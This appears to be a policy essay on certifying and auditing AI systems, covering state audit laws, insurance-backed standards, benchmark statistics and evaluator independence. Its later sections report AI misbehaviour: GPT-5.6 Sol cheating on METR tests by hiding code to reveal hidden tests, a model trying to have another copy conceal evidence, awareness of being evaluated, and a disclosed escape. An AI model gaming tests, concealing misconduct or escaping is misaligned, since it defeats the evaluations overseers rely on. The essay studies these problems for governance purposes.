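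The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance, introduced AIUC-1 in 2025 for AI agents. The standard has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor checks the policies of the company under review, and testers attack the agent itself at least once a quarter. If the shops' chatbot could issue refunds on its own, the testers might try to talk it into refunding shoes that nobody had bought.

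AIUC-1 is the closest of the three to product certification as ISO/IEC defines it, because it combines a written requirement, tests of the product, a decision by an outside party and repeated checks. AIUC revises the standard every few months, so two certificates issued a few months apart may be based on different requirements.

The link to insurance is the most interesting part of the scheme because it gives insurers a financial reason to want a strict standard. If a certified agent refunds a thousand purchases that were never made, an insurer may have to pay. This incentive is much weaker for an intermediary that earns a commission on each policy than for the insurer that pays the claims. Insurance also works best for losses that are frequent enough to price, like bad refunds, and no private policy would cover the full cost of a biological attack.

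### AVERI's assurance levels

Two auditors can examine the same developer and both report that they found no serious problem, although one spent a week reading documents that the company had selected and the other spent six months in its offices. AVERI wants reports to make that difference visible. Its January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the institute, and many co-authors, proposes four AI assurance levels:

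| Level | What the audit involves |
|---|---|
| 1 | A short audit of particular systems, with limited access to non-public information |
| 2 | A longer look at the organisation, with more internal access and less reliance on the company's own statements |
| 3 | Enough verification to rule out significant deception by the company |
| 4 | Continuous verification, strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty |

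The levels indicate how reliable an audit is, while the auditor's findings cover the model's safety. A level 4 audit could therefore establish very reliably that a model is dangerous.

Most outside testing today is at level 1. AVERI recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Levels 3 and 4 depend on verification methods that still need research, such as ways for the auditor to confirm that the tested model is the one the company sells.

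Moving from level 1 to level 2 matters most for incidents like the escape OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, which outside testers of a finished model would probably have missed. An auditor who could read the incident log and interview the engineers would have had a fair chance of noticing weak test environments before a model escaped. This is a good argument for auditing organisations as well as models, and private auditors could start without a new law if developers gave them access.

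### The final texts of three state laws

Legislators in California and Illinois have taken up parts of this programme. They wrote three laws with quite different effects.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Auditors that a state agency designates | Anyone who registers with the state | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
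| Against what | Methods the auditor proposes, under criteria the agency has yet to write | State law, using recognised industry standards where they exist | The Act's safety and transparency duties, including the developer's own framework |
| Legal effect | Evidence in a lawsuit | Unregistered auditors may not sell compliance audits | Large developers must have a yearly audit or face a fine |
| From when | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

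SB 813 originally went much further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the official summaries of successive versions, describes an early version in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators removed the presumption. A later version, which technology trade associations opposed, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but legislators dropped the commission too.

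In the version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency designates "independent verification organisations". Applicants must explain their qualifications and propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are not controlled by the companies they assess. Designated organisations may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. The agency will also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation.

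No company has to hire a registered auditor. If a person sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge or jury may therefore give the audit a lot of weight or hardly any. This official effect is defined, but it is much weaker than the presumption in the early bill.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, bars anyone not on a state register from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 2029, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The laboratory that sent 1,000 attack prompts to the chatbot for a client probably wouldn't need to register, because its test wasn't that kind of assessment.

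Registration is much easier than accreditation. An auditor gives its name, the laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a written procedure that names the standards it uses. It must also state the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, but the agency does not have to test whether the claim is true. Auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, while the notice that registration is not a state endorsement only has to appear on the agency's website, so some buyers will mistake the number for an endorsement.

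The rules on reports are better. An auditor must list the matters it didn't assess and any gaps in its evidence or access, then sign and date the report. If a developer refused to show the auditor its incident log, the client's copy of the report would have to record that. Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting the report and independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, which makes it easier for the large accounting firms to enter the market.

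Neither of California's bills requires developers to have an independent audit, and Illinois had already passed a law that does, so ByoViral's summary is wrong to describe them as the first US laws to require independent audits of AI. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards later audit requirements, and she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

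Illinois took that further step in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It applies from January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets these conditions if that is later.

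The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. On a strict reading, however, it excludes the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

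The developer writes the framework, including thresholds such as the 20% success rate in simulated break-ins. The auditor can determine whether the developer ran the test, applied its threshold and took the steps it promised. The Act doesn't require an assessment of whether the threshold was sensible, nor does it require outside testing of the model. However, the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the report on each model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

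SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but AI safety has few that are generally accepted, although evaluators have begun writing their own, such as AEF-1. Auditors must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but no agency checks this in advance.

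The developer must give its auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, normally receives Model Reports in full.

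A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. It faces the same penalties if it breaks its own framework, so an auditor who reports a deviation gives the attorney general a lead. A favourable report creates no presumption that the developer complied. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The published report will probably worry such a company more than the fine.

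### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access |
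| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems |
| Independent external auditor | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the process and receive the reports of the internal team and the auditor |

Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that the design resembles the way large companies handle their accounts. He added that it would work only if auditors could see the underlying records, including how models changed over time and behaved after release.

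The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would help police one another. The signatories accepted only that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might conceivably face a claim for misleading its customers, but it would not have broken any duty the Accord creates.

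The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which supporters of private standards would call an example of the system working. Crowell & Moring points out that this may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors that agree on safety rules may also be agreeing on how quickly to release products. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development. A law requiring common standards would make the antitrust objection easier to answer, so companies that want to cooperate have a self-interested reason to support legislation.

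### Certifying people or accrediting firms

In its September 2025 roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, the British government compared three kinds of official approval to work out which should come first: certifying or registering the individuals who do the work, certifying their processes, and accrediting their firms.

Accrediting firms makes some sense because the UK already has a national accreditation body and buyers hire firms. But accreditation covers specified work, and two laboratories that test chatbots may have almost no methods in common. The roadmap judged it too early to accredit firms and favoured starting with professionals. The government planned to bring together interested organisations to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to a certification or registration scheme.

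The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An examiner can ask a tester to explain why 12 unsafe replies to 1,000 chosen prompts don't give a rate for all customers, and the right answer will stay the same when someone invents a better attack. But a qualified tester still works for a firm that wants to keep its clients. Firms set the deadlines and decide which findings go in the report, so a register of qualified individuals would do less about commercial pressure than rules for firms would. California's registration of auditors applies mainly to businesses, though it includes some rules for the individuals on an audit. Illinois doesn't approve firms or individuals in advance.

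### Choosing a lenient assessor

In nearly all these schemes, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. Critics say assessors will therefore compete for clients by being lenient. This can happen without any dishonesty. For example, three auditors may sincerely disagree about how often a developer should repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities. If the developer talks to all three before signing a contract, it will tend to pick the least demanding one. The strict auditors lose business and either relax their standards or leave the market.

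| Scheme | Main safeguards | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Accreditation bodies oversee accredited certifiers | The organisation picks its certifier and may pick an unaccredited one |
| AILuminate | Hidden prompts and one scoring rule for everyone | MLCommons' members include companies whose products it grades |
| AIUC-1 | Insurers can lose money on bad certificates | AIUC gains business when more companies qualify |
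| SB 813 | No payment by result, and the state can end a designation | A designation brings few legal advantages to lose |
| AB 1405 | Auditors may not assess their own work, and the state can remove them from the register | An auditor can take a job with the client as soon as the audit is over |
| SB 315 | No financial interests, no payment by result, and a published report | A developer can change auditor every year |
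| White House Accord | A board committee receives the auditor's reports | No outside body enforces it |

Most of these safeguards deal with bribes and business ties and do little about a company that shops around among honest auditors. AILuminate comes closest to preventing that, because every system is judged by the same rule, but a fixed test can cover only what its designers thought to include. Publication in Illinois should also help. Journalists and investors can notice if one auditor finds nothing wrong at four developers in a row while its rivals find problems everywhere, provided the redactions leave enough to compare. By contrast, California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the client.

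California's legislators also weakened one rule while amending AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final text bars this only during the audit. The 12-month gap now applies before an audit, to individuals who recently worked for the client on the matter being audited.

The history of SB 813 shows a tradeoff in how much legal weight to give a certificate. A presumption of reasonable care would have made certificates valuable, which would have given every developer a strong reason to look for an easy certifier. The weak effect in the final law gives developers less reason to cheat, but also less reason to buy an assessment at all. Legislators can avoid this tradeoff only by making assessors stricter as they make certificates more valuable. One way, which neither California nor Illinois has tried, is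 for the state to choose the auditor from its own register and make the developer pay, as regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat did in an experiment with pollution auditors.

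## Whether current tests measure enough to support a certificate

Even a strict, independent assessor can lack enough evidence to support a certificate if the tests measure too little. Supporters of certification accept that AI tests are immature and expect them to improve through use. Electrical safety is an encouraging precedent, since the laboratory that became UL began testing when electric lighting was still new and revised its standards as it learned more. People who rely on a test also have a reason to look for its faults.

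Sceptics think buyers and officials would read more into a certificate than the tests support. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, doubts that results are very informative about untested settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to groups of agents. Neither thinks testing is useless. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, calls evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about safety. The dispute is over whether that evidence is good enough to certify that a product meets a requirement.

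### Two meanings of 80%

Even a score, the simplest basis for a certificate, can be ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, separates two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

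Suppose a laboratory asks the shops' chatbot 100 questions about refunds, ten times each. It answers 80 correctly every time and the other 20 incorrectly every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no sampling error, because asking the same questions again would presumably give the same answers.

To estimate generalized accuracy, the laboratory treats the 100 questions as a sample of what customers might ask. Another 100 might include 15 that the chatbot can't answer, or 26. The laboratory averages the chatbot's scores on each question, which here always gives 1 or 0. The standard deviation of those averages is 0.4. Dividing it by 10, the square root of the number of questions, gives a standard error of 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the chatbot's generalized accuracy is estimated at 80%, plus or minus about 8 points.

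If the pass mark is 75%, the chatbot clearly passes on benchmark accuracy. On generalized accuracy, the interval runs from 72% to 88%, so the result doesn't show whether it passes. Repeating each question ten times doesn't help, because the repeats only measure how consistently the chatbot answers that question. A laboratory that treated the 1,000 answers as 1,000 separate questions would report a margin of about 2.5 points and pass the chatbot with far too much confidence. The laboratory would need about 250 different questions, with the same 80% result, to raise the bottom of the interval to 75%.

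A buyer usually wants to know generalized accuracy, since its customers will ask questions that aren't on the laboratory's list. Benchmark accuracy is easier to certify because a second laboratory can ask the same questions and check the figure. NIST's *New Report* notes that in tests of 22 leading models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A certificate that ranked products by benchmark accuracy could therefore put one ahead of another because of the questions that happened to be on the list.

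Keller and colleagues also offer a way to narrow the interval without adding questions. They use a generalized linear mixed model to estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's capability. This method gave accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods, with tighter intervals. It requires more assumptions, some of which testers can check.

The same method shows whether a model fails consistently. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both a task about reading small tables and a task about judging logical arguments. On the table task, their results were more consistent on any single question but varied more between questions. A firm whose chatbot always fails on the same refund question can find the problem and fix it. If the chatbot instead fails now and then on any question, customers with identical problems will get different answers. The average score could be 83%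 in either case.

On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. If a standards committee had experts choose "hard" questions for a certification test, they might choose ones that are easy for models.

No formula can determine which questions count as similar. If the laboratory wrote all 100 refund questions in polite English, the 8-point margin covers other polite English questions but not those from a customer who writes in Polish or lies about a receipt. Many reports don't meet even this standard, and NIST has observed that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars. NIST asks for them in its AI 800-2 draft on running benchmarks, but its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practice in the field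 as "only beginning to emerge".

### Three results from one test

A statistical margin assumes that the tester knows which answers count as correct. With AI agents, deciding what counts as correct is sometimes the hardest part. METR, a non-profit that measures what agents can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is the time the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

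The model cheated often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts:

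| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under the limit in the first row of the table and over it in the last. In the middle row, nobody could tell whether it was over or under.

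A standard that required everyone to use one method would make the results comparable, but it would not make 11.3 hours the right answer. The usual method scores a model that breaks out of a test's rules as having failed the task, even though the model has shown a skill that matters for safety. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a laboratory could change the result without meaning to.

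METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. This is a reasonable expert judgement, and an official at the AI Office could weigh it along with everything else known about the model. A certifier would have difficulty using it, because it does not rest on the measurement that was supposed to decide the matter.

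### Faults in the questions

In METR's case the model's behaviour spoiled the measurement. A benchmark can also be flawed from the start, and both sides of the argument can cite the history of SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 to fix flaws in an earlier version. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems.

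In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests rejected correct solutions over details, such as the name of a function that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with. But the 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a capable model that had never seen the answers might score no higher than about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

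OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Each model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its identification number. Models that had seen a problem during training were more likely to solve it.

Bad tests lower the score and leaked answers raise it, so a buyer who sees 80% can't tell how much either fault has changed the figure. OpenAI has an interest in how the industry measures coding models because it sells them. But its own models did well on the benchmark it was criticising, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

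OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. Engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and AI agents under human supervision counted 200. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty and withdraws its recommendation. Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass, which should worry certifiers more than unfair rejections do.

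Supporters of certification can fairly say that standards mature through this kind of correction. Within about 18 months, heavy use revealed faults that careful review had missed, and OpenAI notes that AI models now make such faults easier to find. However, the benchmark improved without a certificate. If a regulator had accepted SWE-bench Verified scores in 2024, companies would have held certificates based on faulty questions until 2026, and many would then have moved to a replacement that also had faults.

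A certificate would also give developers a stronger reason to aim at the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a chapter in a textbook on measuring AI, calls this problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to do well on it. The chapter's example is an index of how open AI companies are about their models. Scores rose sharply after the first edition, which the chapter attributes to companies learning which disclosures the index counted. Electrical goods can be designed to pass a test too, but a kettle designed to pass an overheating test will usually overheat less, whereas a model that has memorised 500 fixes hasn't become a better programmer.

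### From the benchmark to the laboratory

A perfectly scored benchmark might still fail to predict the harm people care about. Measurement specialists call this a question of criterion validity, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* lists among the kinds of evidence needed to move from a score to a claim. One expensive experiment has examined criterion validity in biology, where models have beaten experts on written tests about laboratory work. Officials worry that such models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

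*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

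Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of the usual level of statistical significance. Participants had trouble getting correct answers about assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

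A certifier might have failed these models on written benchmarks because they answered questions about viruses too well, and passed them on the trial, but the trial can't support that verdict either. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. An analysis that the team added later, pooling all the tasks, suggests that AI raised success on a typical task by about 1.4 times, but its interval also includes no effect.

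Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer systems and more practised users might do better. They separated the work into stages and supplied the materials, which made the work easier than a real project. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members built the models, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

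Researchers call this kind of experiment an uplift study because it measures how much a model increases what people can do. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers methodological problems with these trials and possible solutions. On 24 November 2026 NIST released the first public draft of SP 2400-801, on good practice in evaluating uplift, and it will accept comments until 22 February 2027. A standard for biological risk written today would have no agreed procedure to cite, and the NIST document will be voluntary even when final.

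### Models that can tell a test from real use

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves in the test roughly as it will behave afterwards. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

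This makes a good result harder to interpret. METR found the misbehaviour it saw somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A pass mark can't easily account for that. Under a rule that allowed no more than five attempts at concealment in 1,000 tasks, a model with no detected attempts would pass, but the certifier could not tell whether it had behaved honestly or avoided detection.

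Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. If he is right, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to finish the task it was given. That distorts a measurement, but it is much less alarming than a model behaving well in order to be released. His evidence concerns current models, so a certificate that lasts several years would need similar evidence for each model that replaces them.

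Some products in other industries have detected when they were being tested. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring cars on the road. The EU kept its certificates and added a road test. The AI equivalent would be to examine what a model does in ordinary use, but the developer holds those records. METR points out that outsiders can't use the usual pre-release tests to check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

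### Risks with few tests

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks, and the available tests would cover these very unevenly even if models were honest and accurately scored. Vanschoren (2025) reviewed the tests in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. He describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature. He finds several efforts under way for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while tests of harmful manipulation are at an early stage. His report is an external study that doesn't commit the Commission, and he worked from a draft of the Code.

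The number of tests is a poor guide to coverage. Vanschoren cites a survey that found 144 safety evaluations, but many are very narrow, and many use questions written by AI models, which can make the results unreliable. He recommends that human experts also attack the models, because a fixed list of questions may miss harms that nobody foresaw. He proposes that developers run the expensive safety tests only on models that exceed a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses. That would save money, but he warns that a model with unremarkable general scores can still be dangerous in one area, and a threshold based on general scores could exempt it from those tests.

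Bench-2-CoP, a 2025 project by Prandi and colleagues, used a language model to sort nearly 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. Many of the relevant questions dealt with hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI development, which are central to the risk of losing control. The count covers only popular benchmarks, and specialist evaluators do test for some of these abilities. It is still strong evidence against basing a certificate for the models the Code covers on widely used benchmarks.

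Short testing periods can narrow coverage further. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, then received only four. According to AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, which is also the Code's suggested minimum. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If a certificate named the risk and the method but not the number of days, readers could not tell a four-day test from a 20-day one.

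### A certificate for a procedure

Supporters of certification can answer much of this by pointing out that certificates in other industries state that a product passed a defined procedure, not that it is safe in every circumstance. Under the European standard for bicycle helmets, laboratories drop a helmet with a dummy head inside it onto an anvil at a set speed and measure the force on the head. Few cyclists take a pass to mean that the helmet would save them in a collision with a lorry.

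A chatbot certificate could be just as modest. It might state that version 3.2 gave unsafe replies to no more than 2% of a published set of prompts when a named laboratory tested it by a named method. That statement would be true even if none of the prompts concerned refunds. It would also be more useful than the present mixture of private reports, because a chain of shops could compare two products on the same test, as it already can with AILuminate's grades.

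The reply is weaker for the most capable models. Engineers have good reasons to think that a helmet which absorbs more force on a test anvil will absorb more on a road, but the largest public trial in biology suggests that written test scores may overstate how much models help novices. Hong and colleagues add that trials in other fields, including political persuasion, have often produced results that were surprising given the benchmark scores. A model, unlike a helmet, may also recognise that it is being tested. A buyer or official learns very little from a certificate based on a test with no established link to the harm.

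Reading the certificate modestly, as only a record of a procedure, also conflicts with the legal effect its supporters want. Under the presumption of conformity, a system that follows a cited standard on accuracy counts as meeting the AI Act's requirement to be appropriately accurate, which concerns its performance in use. If the standard for CV-screening software sets a pass mark of 80% on 100 test applications, software that reaches it will be presumed appropriately accurate for every applicant in Europe. Supporters can defend either the modest reading or the strong legal effect alone, but to defend both they need evidence that the procedure predicts performance in use.

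### Evidence that would settle the question

Some of that evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Several laboratories could test the same version of a chatbot by the same written method and compare their results, as laboratories in other fields already do. A 2% limit would be useful if five laboratories counted between 9 and 15 unsafe replies in 1,000, but not if they counted between 5 and 60, because the same chatbot would pass at one laboratory and fail at another. *AI Cartography* (2026) divides the variation in leaderboard scores among sources such as the design of the model, the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the result and the way the contributor tuned and deployed the model. A standards body could use the same statistical method to find out how much a result depends on who ran the test.

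Even if laboratories agreed on a product's score, someone would still have to track certified and uncertified products in use to learn whether the score predicts customers' safety. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes ARIA, a NIST programme that combines model tests, deliberate attacks, and field tests in which people use a system in realistic conditions. A field study of 40 shop chatbots could compare their laboratory scores with how often they give real customers unsafe replies. If the chatbots with the best scores also gave unsafe replies least often, supporters of certification could have a strong case for such products within a year or two.

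Testers could also check for leaked answers by giving the same models a public benchmark and a hidden one of similar difficulty, then repeating the comparison after a certificate began to depend on the public one. If scores on the public benchmark rose further above those on the hidden one, that would suggest developers were fitting their models to the public test. NIST's AITE programme already uses hidden data, unlike many public leaderboards, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

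Evidence about rare and severe harms would take far more work to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in the biology trial's internet group, researchers would need at least 250 novices in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They would also have to repeat the trial often enough to keep up with new models. Nobody can run an equivalent trial for loss of control. The nearest substitute would be to spend months comparing a model's behaviour in tests with records of its work inside the company, with enough access to look for signs that it acts differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched.

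## Who is qualified and independent enough to test

An official who accepts a test report also accepts many of the tester's decisions, such as which prompts to use, which replies count as unsafe, and how to score a model that cheated. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending only on how cheating was scored. Few officials could repeat a month of attacks on an unreleased model to check the results, so they have to judge the tester as well as the report.

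In older fields, accreditation bodies decide who is qualified and independent enough to test by assessing a laboratory's competence and impartiality for specific test methods. AI testing has few settled methods, so public bodies and testers have started to write rules about who may test. The EU's Code of Practice requires external evaluators to be expert and independent, and California will register auditors from 2029. Neither provides a scale for comparing testers.

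Expertise and independence are also hard to combine, because many people who can test the most capable models learned to do so at the companies that build them, or alongside their staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who assessed nuclear safety before he worked on AI evaluation for the British government, expects anyone with the right skills to have had contact with the companies. Anka Reuel of Stanford says that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. Including them would enlarge the pool of testers, although a university team still needs the developer's permission to test a model before release.

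### The AI Office's scores

The Code calls for "significant expertise" without defining how much, and for financial independence without limiting fees. The AI Office wants to replace such phrases with scores. In June 2026 it invited evaluators and policy researchers to apply for a workshop on this. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) lists two grounds for selection: experience evaluating models for systemic risks, or a good record of writing about how to govern such evaluations. The Office chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended online on 15 July. It presented a proposal, took comments, and published a report with its answers on 21 October.

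The European Commission says the aim is to develop all or part of a system for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. The criteria resemble those in the Code. Participants liked the proposal overall but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying how the scoring would work and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence.

Financial independence is hard to score. A laboratory that earns a fifth of its income from each of five developers seems safer than one with a single client, but all its income comes from the same industry, and all five clients could leave if it gets a reputation for harsh reports. A non-profit that charges nothing has no client income to count, yet it may depend on the same five companies for free use of their models. Independence of management is similarly hard to score, because an investor might own part of both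 the developer and the laboratory without running either.

How the Office combines the scores will matter as much as the criteria. If it scored expertise and independence out of five and added the two, a developer's former subsidiary with brilliant staff could get 5 for expertise and 1 for independence, the same total as a competent and fairly independent laboratory with 3 for each. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent high expertise from making up for low independence.

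However, the Code lets a provider go ahead without an outside test if it can't find a qualified evaluator, so a strict minimum score makes that exception easier to claim by ruling out more laboratories. The risk is greatest in new areas such as loss of control, where few organisations have a track record. The Office could accept a lower score there for a year or two, as long as the provider counted the evaluator's inexperience as extra uncertainty.

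The requirements apply only to evaluators that providers engage under the Code. The Office's call excludes the Scientific Panel and the experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. A laboratory might therefore score well enough to test a model for Google but still fail the Commission's separate check. The Office describes the October report as its current view, which may change as the field develops, so no laboratory can yet advertise itself as qualified based on the report.

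### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators were already using their own standard while the AI Office worked on its scores. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which covers independence, access and transparency and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards its staff helped to write. METR, SecureBio and the non-profit research group Transluce were among the first organisations to use it. In ISO/IEC terms, a completed checklist is a first-party declaration because evaluators fill it in about themselves.

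Self-declaration can still be useful. The public knows that SecureBio had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra because SecureBio published its answers. Readers can compare that with the recommended 20 and discount the result, whatever the developer writes about it.

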